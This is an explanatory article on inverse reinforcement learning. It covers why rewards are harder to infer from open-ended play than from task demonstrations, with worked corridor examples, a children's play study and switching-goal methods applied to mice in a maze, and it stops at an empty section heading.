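# Learning Reward Functions from Human Play, and Why Open-Ended Data Is Harder to Learn From Than Task Data

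## Reward functions, demonstrations and play data

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes a record of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function, a rule for scoring situations, that would explain it. Arora and Doshi (2018), surveying the field, describe this as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which saves a designer from writing the reward function by hand. Most of the early work used demonstrations of a known task, such as driving to an address. Play is harder to learn from because people set their own goals, change them and drop them, and a recording does not mark where one goal ends and the next begins.

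Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up blocks, gather materials and build. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has neither explicit goals nor a storyline. In one imaginary minute, a player with no assigned task breaks two logs off a tree, follows a sheep for a few seconds, digs into a hillside, stacks four blocks of dirt and walks away. A recording of that minute holds the screen images and the matching key presses and mouse movements. It contains 1,200 actions at 20 steps a second, the rate that Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a Minecraft project at OpenAI. Breaking a single log takes 60 of those actions. A program could learn from the recording to fell a tree by walking up to it, facing the trunk and continuing to attack. It is much less clear what the program could learn about the dirt, because the four blocks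 may have been the start of a hut, a lookout post or nothing in particular.

The usual vocabulary for such questions comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. A *state* is the whole situation at one moment: where the player stands, what the player carries, where the sheep is. (The screen shows only part of this, so programs trained on recordings often work from a run of recent images instead.) An *action* is what the player does in one step. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* R attaches a number to each state, or to each action in a state; for someone gathering wood it might be 1 whenever a log enters the inventory and 0 otherwise. The *discounted return* adds up the rewards from now on and counts later ones for less:

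R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 per step, a log collected three seconds from now is worth 0.55 now, and one collected a minute from now is worth about six millionths, so modelling Minecraft at this speed requires a γ much closer to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected return under a given reward function, usually by trial and error. IRL is used to infer the reward function from behaviour.

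### Copying the player or explaining the player

The more direct way to learn from a demonstration is *behavioural cloning*, which leaves rewards out altogether. A network receives the state and puts out a probability for every possible action. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximise the log-probability of the actions that the person took:

Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

A recorded action contributes −0.69 to this sum if the network gave it a probability of 50%, and −4.6 if the network gave it 1%, so training most strongly corrects predictions that gave the recorded action a low probability. Baker and colleagues trained their Minecraft agent this way, and they note that cloning can need a lot of data because the network has to infer the player's intent from past images alone. The player's aims matter to a clone only because they help it predict the next key press. Just after the second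 log, a good clone would put some probability on a third log, some on the sheep and some on whatever else players tend to do at that point, without separately modelling their reasons.

IRL treats the same key presses as choices and looks for a reward under which they were sensible ones. For that it needs a model of how people choose when they have a given reward. Perfect choice is a poor model, since one fumbled key would then rule out the reward the player was really following. The common assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often:

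π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all available actions gives the probabilities. The number β sets how reliably the player picks the better action. Suppose that continuing with the tree has a Q of 2 and following the sheep has a Q of 1. At β = 0, the player chooses each option half the time. At β = 1, the player continues with the tree 73% of the time, and at β = 5, more than 99% of the time. As β grows without limit, the probability of continuing with the tree approaches 100%.

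The formula depends only on the product of β and Q, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish strong preferences pursued carelessly from mild preferences pursued carefully. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. A program can use the formula to infer a reward from recorded actions. It proposes a reward, computes Q, calculates how probable the recorded actions are, and changes the reward to make them more probable. Often many different rewards make the actions equally probable, a problem called reward ambiguity.

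### From Ng and Russell to maximum entropy

That difficulty was already central when Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem. They assumed optimal behaviour and began with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the person's entire policy. Their first result describes every reward function for which that policy is the best one. Jordan Alexander gives the condition in an explainer from 2018, The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Call the action that the policy picks in each state action 1. Let the matrix P₁ hold the chances of moving from each state to each other state under that action, let Pₐ do the same for some alternative a, and let I be the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

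(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the person's expected return from each state. The condition therefore requires the action taken to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those that any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because it makes all states equally good and any behaviour optimal. To rule out such trivial solutions, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives, and they added a penalty on large rewards. Linear programming can efficiently find the reward that best satisfies these preferences. They presented the preferences as natural heuristics, which do not guarantee that the chosen reward is the one the person had.

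Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn from an expert without that guarantee. Their example is highway driving, where a driver weighs a safe following distance, speed, a preference for the middle lane and other factors, but could not say how much each one counts. They describe each state by a list of such features, φ(s), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(s). The expected return of a policy is then w·μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If a learner's totals are within a small distance ε of the expert's, its return is also within ε of the expert's for any suitably bounded weights.

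In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm chooses the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights leave the expert ahead by more than ε. The result is a policy, or a mixture of policies, about as good as the expert. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may never find the true reward. Tucker and colleagues write that, as a result, the learner will not surpass the expert and may perform arbitrarily badly in a world with the same reward but different dynamics.

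Matching feature totals leaves the choice of policy ambiguous, because many policies produce the same totals, and when the demonstrator makes mistakes, matching them may require a mixture of policies. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolved this ambiguity with a principle from statistics. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the observed totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond those totals. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely and paths with higher reward are exponentially more likely.

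This model applies the Boltzmann formula to whole paths rather than to each choice along the way, which can give different probabilities. For example, suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B, and one branches off at the first fork while the other two share a stretch and divide later. If a driver chooses afresh at every fork, the early branch gets 50% of the traffic and the others get 25% each, whereas in the path model each road gets a third.

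Ziebart and colleagues tested the idea on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Given a trip's start and destination, the most likely path under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The best version of the fork-by-fork model reached 77.7%, and a model that always chose the fastest route reached 72.4%. How the researchers prepared the data matters more here than this narrow lead. They split the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough, and discarded about 30% as too short, too noisy or "too cyclic". Each remaining trip had a known destination, which served as its goal, so the learned reward only had to capture how drivers prefer to get there. The minute of Minecraft has no such stops, and the same filter would have discarded much of it as too cyclic.

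The 2008 method treats random outcomes only approximately. Its successor handles them properly, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### Why learn a reward as well as a policy

Inferring a reward is harder than cloning. The argument for doing it starts from a premise that, according to Abbeel and Ng, underlies all of reinforcement learning, which is that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose the Minecraft player wanted shelter before dark. A clone trained only on play in forests has learned to walk up to trees, which helps little in a desert. With a reward for being under a roof at nightfall, a sand hut still earns more reward than no hut, and a planner can work out how to build one.

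People can also read a reward function as a list of preferences, which a cloned network doesn't provide. The weights that Ziebart and colleagues learned convert to seconds, so they show how much extra time a taxi driver would accept to avoid a hard left turn, and that each extra road segment counts the same as 1.4 more seconds of driving.

The learner may even outperform its demonstrator. The Boltzmann model treats the demonstrator's mistakes as noise, so a policy that maximises the learned reward can avoid them. Tucker and colleagues count this as a key advantage over the earlier methods, but their 2018 experiments fell short of it. The demonstrations came from a trained program, not people. In Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks, their best versions performed about as well as that program. In the racing game Enduro, the learned policies accelerated and stayed on the road but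 kept hitting other cars, and they scored far below the demonstrator's 400-odd points.

AI safety researchers are also interested in IRL. Stuart Russell in particular has proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values, as Owain Evans and a co-author describe in an Alignment Forum post. This use is more demanding than Abbeel and Ng's, where the reward only has to reproduce good driving. To act on people's values in new circumstances, a machine needs to learn the reward function those people actually have.

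### Play data and task data

*Task data* are recordings of people carrying out an assigned task, usually cut into separate attempts and labelled. *Play data* are recordings of people acting without an assigned task, choosing and changing their own goals. The contrast owes much to *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019), in which people steered a simulated robot arm at a desk however they liked. The researchers describe an operator who sees a ball next to a cup, pictures the ball in the cup, considers ways of getting it there (placing, tossing, bouncing), then chooses one and does it. They stress that this behaviour is deliberate, not random. But the log contains only sensor readings and the operator's commands, not the goal the operator had in mind.

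The same recording setup can produce both kinds of data. Baker and colleagues first told their paid players only to "play the survival mode of Minecraft like you normally would". Later they assigned specific tasks: collecting as much wood as possible, building a basic house in ten minutes, and obtaining a diamond pickaxe in twenty. They also asked players to start a new world every half hour, which interrupted play but didn't set a goal.

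Many recordings fall between task data and play data. A researcher may give an instruction so vague that participants still have to decide what it means, or let them choose a goal from a list, which records the goal but not the reason for choosing it. Even nominally free play can include incentives. He et al. collected over 13,300 hours of Minecraft play from more than 18,000 players, and prepared 5,525 hours from 232 of them for release. They assigned no tasks and encouraged players to forget that they were taking part in research. But they also had a language model rate how sociable the players were, and rewarded sociability with extra solo playing time. If a learner inferred from these recordings that players like conversation, some of that apparent preference could be due to the reward.

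Developmental psychologists already have a scale for such cases. *Accessing the Inaccessible* (Zosh, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2018) places play on a spectrum according to who starts the activity, who directs it, and whether it has a learning goal. In free play the child starts and directs the activity, and there is no set goal. In guided play an adult sets up the activity with a goal in mind and the child directs it, much as a player does when given a vague instruction. If the adult also directs, the activity is closer to direct instruction. The scale can be applied in practice, as *Inferential talk between teachers and children across play types* (2026) does by sorting 332 episodes of preschool play into free, guided and teacher-directed.

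Zosh and colleagues propose a spectrum partly because definitions of play conflict. Many require that play have no goal outside itself, which, read strictly, would exclude a board game. This requirement also seems to conflict with the behavior of the robot operators, who pursued one goal after another, but the conflict mostly disappears if a goal can be part of the fun. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, found that preschoolers at play used more effort than necessary to fetch or search for things, though four- and five-year-olds acted efficiently in matched tasks where they only had to get the job done. Once the children had chosen a harder method, they carried it out efficiently, for example by jumping straight up for a target out of reach. Chu and Schulz conclude that play is rational relative to utility functions that children make up for themselves. An IRL program whose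 candidate rewards cover only getting the object will fit a low β to these children, modeling them as clumsy. It needs a candidate like "get it by jumping", and the number of such candidates is unlimited.

Self-made rules are also one of the four signatures of play that Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, draw from writers such as Johan Huizinga and the ethologist Gordon Burghardt. The others are repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals held lightly and pursued for their own sake. The researchers left thirteen AI agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for thirty hours without a task, and found all four signatures in their behavior. The agents' instructions described them as curious and easily bored, which must have helped. One agent set itself the challenge of hopping around a ring of eight cubes without touching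 the ground. Another discovered that the catches in its juggling record had not been genuine, so it struck out the record and tried again under stricter rules.

Cloos and colleagues make no claim about whether the agents enjoyed what they did. They had an advantage over researchers who study animals or silent recordings of people, because the agents wrote down what they were doing in English. One agent arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four in the afternoon, stood at the four as the hour hand. Without the transcript, the log would show only that the agent walked to some blocks and stopped.

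## Why changing goals make rewards harder to infer: a worked example

Suppose a corridor has five cells, with a lever in cell 1 and a button in cell 5. A player moves one cell left or right at each step. The player has a free choice only in cells 2, 3 and 4, because each end cell has only one exit. For the task data, someone asks the player twice to press the button, and each time the player walks from cell 1 to cell 5. For the play data, the player walks from cell 1 to cell 5 and back without instructions. Each dataset contains six free choices.

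Assume that a player with a single goal steps towards it with probability 0.9 at every free choice. (In the Boltzmann formula, the values of βQ for the two directions then differ by 2.2, because e to the power 2.2 is about 9.) If the goal is the button, the task data have a probability of 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The play data have a probability of only 0.0007 under the same goal, because the three steps to the right have probability 0.9 each and the three steps to the left have probability 0.1 each.

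Choosing a different reward doesn't help much. If a player has no deadline, a reward that depends only on the cell produces the same probabilities every time the player stands in that cell. Let p be the probability of stepping right from cell 3. The play data contain one step right and one step left from cell 3, which together have probability p(1 − p), at most 0.25. The same is true of cells 2 and 4, so the whole recording has a probability of at most 0.25³, or about 0.016. A reward of zero everywhere reaches that maximum by giving each of the six steps a probability of 0.5. An IRL program that considers only unchanging rewards on cells would therefore infer that the player cares about neither the lever nor the button and steps at random.

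If the player first wants to press the button and then wants to pull the lever, all six choices lead towards the current goal and their probability is again 0.53, 34 times the highest that a single reward on cells can give. An unchanging preference for whichever end the player visited longest ago would fit equally well. To express that preference as a reward, a program has to include the last end visited in its description of the state. Cell 3 on the way out and cell 3 on the way back are then different states, so a single reward can favour going right in one and left in the other.

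Recording another thousand lengths of the corridor would leave the relative odds of these two explanations unchanged, because both predict the same step at every free choice as long as the two goals keep alternating. An experimenter could separate them by moving the player. Just after the player pulls the lever, the experimenter would carry them to cell 5 and then put them down in cell 3, without letting them press the button. If the player wants to press the button, they still haven't done so and will step right with probability 0.9. If they instead prefer the end they visited longest ago, they will step left with probability 0.9, because they have just been to cell 5. The player's next step would therefore favour one explanation over the other by nine to one.

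### Counting goals and finding the switches

The two-goal explanation was easy to think of because the corridor contains two obvious goals. In general, a program has to infer the number of goals, and it can't do this from the fit to the data alone. Suppose the player wanted to reach cell 3, then the button, then cell 3 again, then the lever. Every free choice still leads towards the current goal, so four goals also give the play data a probability of 0.53. If nothing limits the number of goals, the program can explain each step with a separate goal. It therefore needs a penalty on extra goals, and the programmer has to choose the size of that penalty.

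The program also has to infer when the goal changed. With two goals and six choices, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to label the choices with goals. Only one labelling, with the button for the first three choices and the lever for the last three, gives the observed choices a probability of 0.53. Each wrong label replaces a factor of 0.9 with 0.1. If the program treats all 64 labellings as equally likely beforehand, the average probability is exactly 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, the same as for a player who steps at random. The two-goal explanation therefore has an advantage only if the program assumes that a goal lasts for a while. If it allows at most one switch, 12 labellings remain and their average is 0.055, about three and a half times the probability under random stepping. Algorithms that infer switching goals, such as those that researchers have applied to mice in a maze, need some assumption of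 this kind.

Players also give up on goals. Suppose the player sets out from cell 1, turns round in cell 4 and walks back. This shorter recording has five free choices. Its probability is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, if the player wanted the button, lost interest one step short of it and then wanted the lever. The probability is the same if the player wanted to reach cell 4 and then the lever. A program that treats turning points as goals would infer that the player wanted to reach cell 4.

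The player may also have wanted nothing at either end. If the player enjoys pacing and keeps going in the same direction with probability 0.9 until a wall is in the way, the original play data again has a probability of 0.53. *Play*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives other examples, such as an eight-year-old chasing a pretend monster around the kitchen. It speculates that people find such invented problems rewarding because the problems support thinking, whether or not anyone learns from them. Researchers have formal measures for some rewards of this kind, such as novelty and control, and a program can include these among its candidates. Anyone who wants to help the player needs to know which explanation is right, because moving the button to cell 2 saves effort for someone who wants to press it but doesn't help someone who just enjoys pacing.

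### Reward ambiguity and shaping

Even the task data leave the reward uncertain. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, makes no difference to what a perfect planner would do, and this ambiguity is harmless. *Potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, produces rewards that look much less alike. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. A reward function R₁ then has the same best policies as

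R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s. The player receives the discounted potential of each state on entering it and pays the full potential on leaving. Since the payment comes one step later, the discount makes the two amounts equal and they cancel. Over an endless path, only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every path from that state has the same amount added to its return, so no policy gains on any other.

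In the corridor, let R₁ give 1 for entering cell 5, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. The new reward, R₂, also gives 9 for entering cell 3 and subtracts 10 for leaving it. The player leaves one step later, when the 10 is discounted to 9, so passing through cell 3 doesn't change the return. A perfect planner with R₂ therefore walks to the button exactly as before, but someone reading R₂ as a list of preferences would think that the player was very fond of cell 3 and only mildly interested in the button.

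Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the full extent of the ambiguity for rewards that rank all policies in the same order. Two rewards do so exactly when a combination of shaping, multiplying by a positive number and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes turns one into the other. (The redistribution must leave the action's average reward unchanged.)

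Shaping also causes trouble when a program uses the wrong discount factor. Suppose a planner uses R₂ with a γ of 0.5. The penalty of 10 for leaving cell 3 now counts for only 5, so each visit brings a net reward of 4, and the best policy is to step in and out of cell 3 forever and ignore the button. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this problem. If shaping doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts, a program that uses the model with the wrong γ isn't guaranteed to learn a reward with the right best policies. They found this surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. However, the theorem is about getting the policies exactly right, and they expect a nearly correct γ to give nearly correct policies.

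### When the reward can change at every step

In the corridor, shaping an unchanging reward leaves five arbitrary numbers, one potential for each cell. A reward that can change at every step leaves many more. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study a player who maximises reward plus entropy, which means that the player also gains something from keeping their actions varied. Drawing on earlier work, they show that a time-varying policy πₜ is the best one for every reward of the form

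rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and νₜ(s) can be any number for each state and step up to the end of the recording. These numbers act like potentials (with the sign reversed), with a new set at every step. The corridor has five states and the play data last eight steps, so there are now 5 × 8 = 40 arbitrary numbers. Setting them all to zero gives a reward of log πₜ, which is −0.1 for an action the player takes with probability 0.9 and −2.3 for one they take with probability 0.1. This reward fits the data perfectly but doesn't explain the player's behavior, since it is simply higher for actions they take more often.

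To narrow down the possibilities, Shehab and colleagues add an assumption about what rewards are usually like. One option is to assume that rewards seldom change. The algorithm for this case starts at the last step and works backwards, looking for the longest stretch that an unchanging reward could explain. Where that reward fails, the algorithm marks a switch and begins a new stretch. They prove that this method finds an explanation with the fewest possible switches, and that its computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem. The other option is to assume that every reward is a mixture of a few features, such as being at home or near water, in proportions that vary over time. The algorithm for this case does not need to be given the features in advance. It looks for rewards that a small number of features could produce, using an approximation because the exact problem is too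 hard.

Both versions need information about how the world works, how strongly the player discounts the future and how the player turns rewards into actions. They also need a lot of data. Shehab and colleagues tested the fewest-switches algorithm on a simulated player whose reward changed five times in 50 steps on a five-by-five grid. The algorithm found all five switches when given the player's exact policy. When given recordings instead, it needed 8 million to do as well. It found an average of 3.5 switches from a million recordings and about one from 200,000.

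All of those recordings came from one schedule, with the same rewards in the same order, switching at the same moments. People at play won't produce recordings like that. Favoring explanations with few switches also gives different results depending on what the researcher includes in the state. If the state contains only the cell and the player has no deadline, the reward must switch at least once to make the walk there and back likely. If the state also contains the last end visited, no switch is needed, and a preference for the end visited longest ago becomes the simpler explanation.

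### Goals or irrationality

In the corridor, the program knew that the player steps towards the current goal nine times out of ten. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a program can learn without that kind of knowledge. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and habits. The program observes the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Every reward belongs to at least one such pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward it is given.

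For the task data, Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions include three players. The first wants nothing and walks to the button anyway. The second gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third, the reversed player, hates the button but chooses actions as badly as possible and so keeps reaching it. The reversed player is the worst of the three because a helper who believed in it would lock the button away.

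Even data from many different corridors may not resolve this, because the strange planners can fit the player's behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a helper could then do. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy under any reward. If the program has not ruled out any rewards, then as far as it can tell, the player could have that one.

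The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of the paper arguing that this fails too. They measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, since applying p to R gives π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Once π is available, it takes only a few extra lines to describe the player who wants nothing or the player whose reward is to do what they do, so both are close to the minimum length. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a believable account of a person is probably longer than these, because it has to specify exactly how biased the person is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for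 goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers' planners would have to include such differences.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last part as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Human goals and biases may be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that generates the behaviour may well work through familiar goals and biases. A similar argument would also count against physics, where one could write a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet physicists don't see this as a reason to distrust simple laws. The comparison with physics is less reassuring for a program that helps people than for one that only predicts what they do next. A predictor doesn't need to divide behaviour into goals and mistakes, but a helper does, because it should serve the goals and make up for the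 mistakes. The objection also doesn't rule out the reversed player, because two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of any explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable that can't be learned from observation alone. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to find out how few assumptions would be enough. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program that doesn't account for over-optimistic planning might infer that the student likes losing sleep.

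Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This alone doesn't rule out the reversed player, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the program is given the person's reward in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to act as the planner, using simulated players in a small grid world. Some of these players were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others were over- or underconfident. Learning the planner led to more accurate inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists know about human biases.

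### How wrong the model of the player can be

A program has to assume something about how people choose, and Skalse and Abate show which errors in that assumption are harmless for the standard models, in the ideal case of unlimited data. A program that assumes people always choose optimally has no guarantee if they deviate from this at all. A program that assumes Boltzmann-rationality will learn a reward with the right best policies from any player who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. The probabilities don't have to follow the exponential formula, so the player could step towards the button 95% of the time in cell 4 but only 60% of the time in cell 2. To learn the correct ranking of all policies, the program needs the Boltzmann assumption to be right in everything except β.

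This guarantee doesn't cover the player who walks there and back. Over the whole recording, they step right and left equally often from each of the three middle cells, so the best action is not the most common one, whether they want the button or the lever. A small amount of noise can't explain this failure, and more recordings of the same walk won't correct it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate model of human choice, except perhaps in very narrow settings. They also cite more encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong model of the player led to large errors in the inferred reward, but a less wrong model led to smaller errors. For play data, it therefore matters in practice how much people depart from choosing the best action more often than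 any other.

### Children who take needless trouble

*Not Playing by the Rules* reports an experiment in which 38 children aged four and five each fetched one thing as a task and another in play, in random order and in different rooms. One room had pencils in a cup on a low desk and more pencils on the wall, at heights where the child had to reach, stretch or jump. The other had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path of coloured dots on the carpet. The experimenter either asked the child for help getting a pencil or the stickers, which was the task, or suggested a game of trying to get them, which was play.

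Some children took needless trouble, by going for a pencil on the wall or by following the spiral, hopping or tiptoeing to the stickers. Seven of the 38 children (18%) did this in the task, and 25 (66%) did it in play. The difference was clearest with the stickers, where 12 of 19 children took needless trouble in play and none did in the task. With the pencils, 13 of 19 did in play and seven of 19 did in the task, a difference that could be due to chance.

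Suppose a program treats the group as a single Boltzmann-rational player who chooses between an easy way and a hard way, and the only reward is for getting the object with little effort. The task figures imply that βQ is about 1.5 higher for the easy way. No β of zero or more fits the play figures. Even at β = 0, when effort makes no difference, the model predicts that half the children will choose the hard way, but two thirds did. To match that figure, β would have to be negative, which describes a player who tries to avoid effort and does it badly, like Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed player. The program could instead match it by changing the reward so that the children like jumping and following spirals.

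Once the children had chosen a harder method, they carried it out efficiently, which favours the second account. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall in play reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took the long way to the stickers kept to the spiral. This is also encouraging for the approach that Shah and colleagues took, because it suggests that children plan in much the same way in tasks and in play once they have chosen what to do. A program could perhaps learn how a child plans from tasks with known rewards, then use that planner to infer what the child wants in play.

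Chu and Schulz deliberately included the spiral and the high pencils, so they knew which candidate rewards to consider, but some children came up with other goals. One used a pencil to swat at another pencil. One walked round the spiral backwards, and another went round it five times, returning the stickers to the box at one point before continuing. The instructions also set the target and included the word "play", so these children had fewer decisions to make than someone playing Minecraft with no assigned goal.

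In two further experiments, children could search for a ball in one drawer or among twelve, and for a musical button on a toy with two buttons or one with eight. When they needed the ball or the music for something else, nine of 40 four- and five-year-olds in the first experiment and ten of 40 in the second started with the larger set. When they were offered a game of hide-and-seek, 24 and 30 chose the larger set, though 24 is close enough to half that chance could explain it. The task always came before the game, so some children may simply have wanted a change.

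Before the search in the game began, Chu and Schulz also asked each child which place would be easier if they really wanted to find the thing. Of the four- and five-year-olds who had just chosen the larger set, 15 of 24 in the first experiment and 21 of 30 in the second pointed to the smaller one. So most of them had not mistaken the larger set for the easier place to search.

The answers from the 29 three-year-olds in the second experiment were less helpful. Seventeen chose the larger set for the task and 22 for the game, and only 12 could say which search was easier. Chu and Schulz suggest that they may have been unable to compare the two searches, or unable to resist the more exciting one. They also suggest that three-year-olds may care less about efficiency, or more about play, even when an adult has given them a job.

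## Inferring goals that switch: mice in a maze and human-operated robot arms

Several research groups have used the same recordings of mice to test methods for inferring switching goals. The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in which ten thirsty mice moved freely through a dark maze for seven hours. The maze adjoined the home cage and forked six times on the way to any dead end, so it had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 places. A port at one dead end supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. The mice made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour and learned the way to the port after about ten drinks. Another ten mice, which were not deprived of water, moved freely through a maze without a port.

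Nobody gave the mice a task, so the recordings resemble play data, although the researchers gave the first ten mice one strong motive by making them thirsty. Arora and Doshi note that when Stuart Russell introduced IRL, he suggested using it to model animals. Neuroscientists have reason to want this because most of their models describe simple choices between two options, and experimenters can't easily see what a mouse in a maze finds rewarding. The maze also suits the algorithms because it has few places and at most four actions in each, the researchers know its layout, and they can compare an inferred goal with the mouse's visits to the port or the home cage.

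### What each method assumes about switching

In this literature, an *intention* is one of several reward functions that a person or animal may be following at a given moment. In 2011 Babes and colleagues proposed grouping whole recordings by intention and fitting one reward function to each group. Their method can separate recordings in which a mouse only looks for water from those in which it only goes home. But if a mouse drinks and then goes home within one recording, the method has to use the same reward function for both trips, which fails for the same reason a single reward function failed in the corridor.

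Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change during a recording, but only gradually. They write the reward at time t as a mixture of a few *goal maps*:

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

Each map uₖ gives a fixed reward to every place in the maze, and the weight αₖ,ₜ sets how much that map counts at time t. The weights follow a random walk with small steps, because a mouse's thirst and tiredness usually change little between one turn and the next. For 127 places and 20 time steps, two maps and their weights require 294 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every place at every step would require 2,540.

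For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the home cage. The water map dominated for about six seconds and the home map after that. For the mice with plenty of water, it found a home map and an "explore" map, which gave many places in the maze some reward and the home cage very little. The contrast between the two groups is good evidence that the method detects real differences in motive, although the second group had no water port, so a strong pull towards one would have been surprising.

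All the recordings in each group share one timetable of weights, so Ashwood and colleagues first had to select similar trips, which left 200 short trips by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others. Few people at play would follow a shared timetable.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, replaced the gradual mixture with abrupt switches. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, assumes that the mouse has exactly one intention at each step and uses a table of probabilities for switching between intentions. If the table makes switching unlikely, intentions tend to last, which is the assumption the program needed in the corridor. But the probabilities depend only on the current intention, so a mouse that has been looking for water for two steps is as likely to give up as one that has been looking for fifty,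 and having just had a drink makes no difference.

On trips like those Ashwood and colleagues used, this method predicted held-out behaviour better than the gradual one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function probably describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve. Switching may not explain the whole advantage, because in their simulated test this method also performed better when both methods had only one intention, so neither could switch.

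Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) added memory to the model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. In their method, SWIRL, the chance of a switch depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on the last few places it visited as well as the current one. They also kept far more of the original behaviour, cutting the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps without first selecting similar trips. SWIRL found three intentions in the thirsty mice, which Ke and colleagues call water, home and explore. They did not give SWIRL the locations of the port or the home cage, yet water segments consistently ended near a visit to the port.

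The memory matters because of the 90-second rule. In the explore intention, SWIRL assigned a mouse already at the port a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while a mouse arriving from elsewhere got 0.7. A reward that depends only on the current place can't express this difference. The "explore" intention also isn't purely a preference for exploring, since reaching the water still earns a substantial reward.

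Exploring had not appeared as a separate goal in the thirsty mice when researchers used the short, similar trips. Selecting those trips had probably removed most of the wandering, much as Ziebart and colleagues removed taxi trips that were "too cyclic". A tidy set of goals inferred from play data may likewise result partly from how researchers prepared the recordings.

### How PRISM divides up a recording

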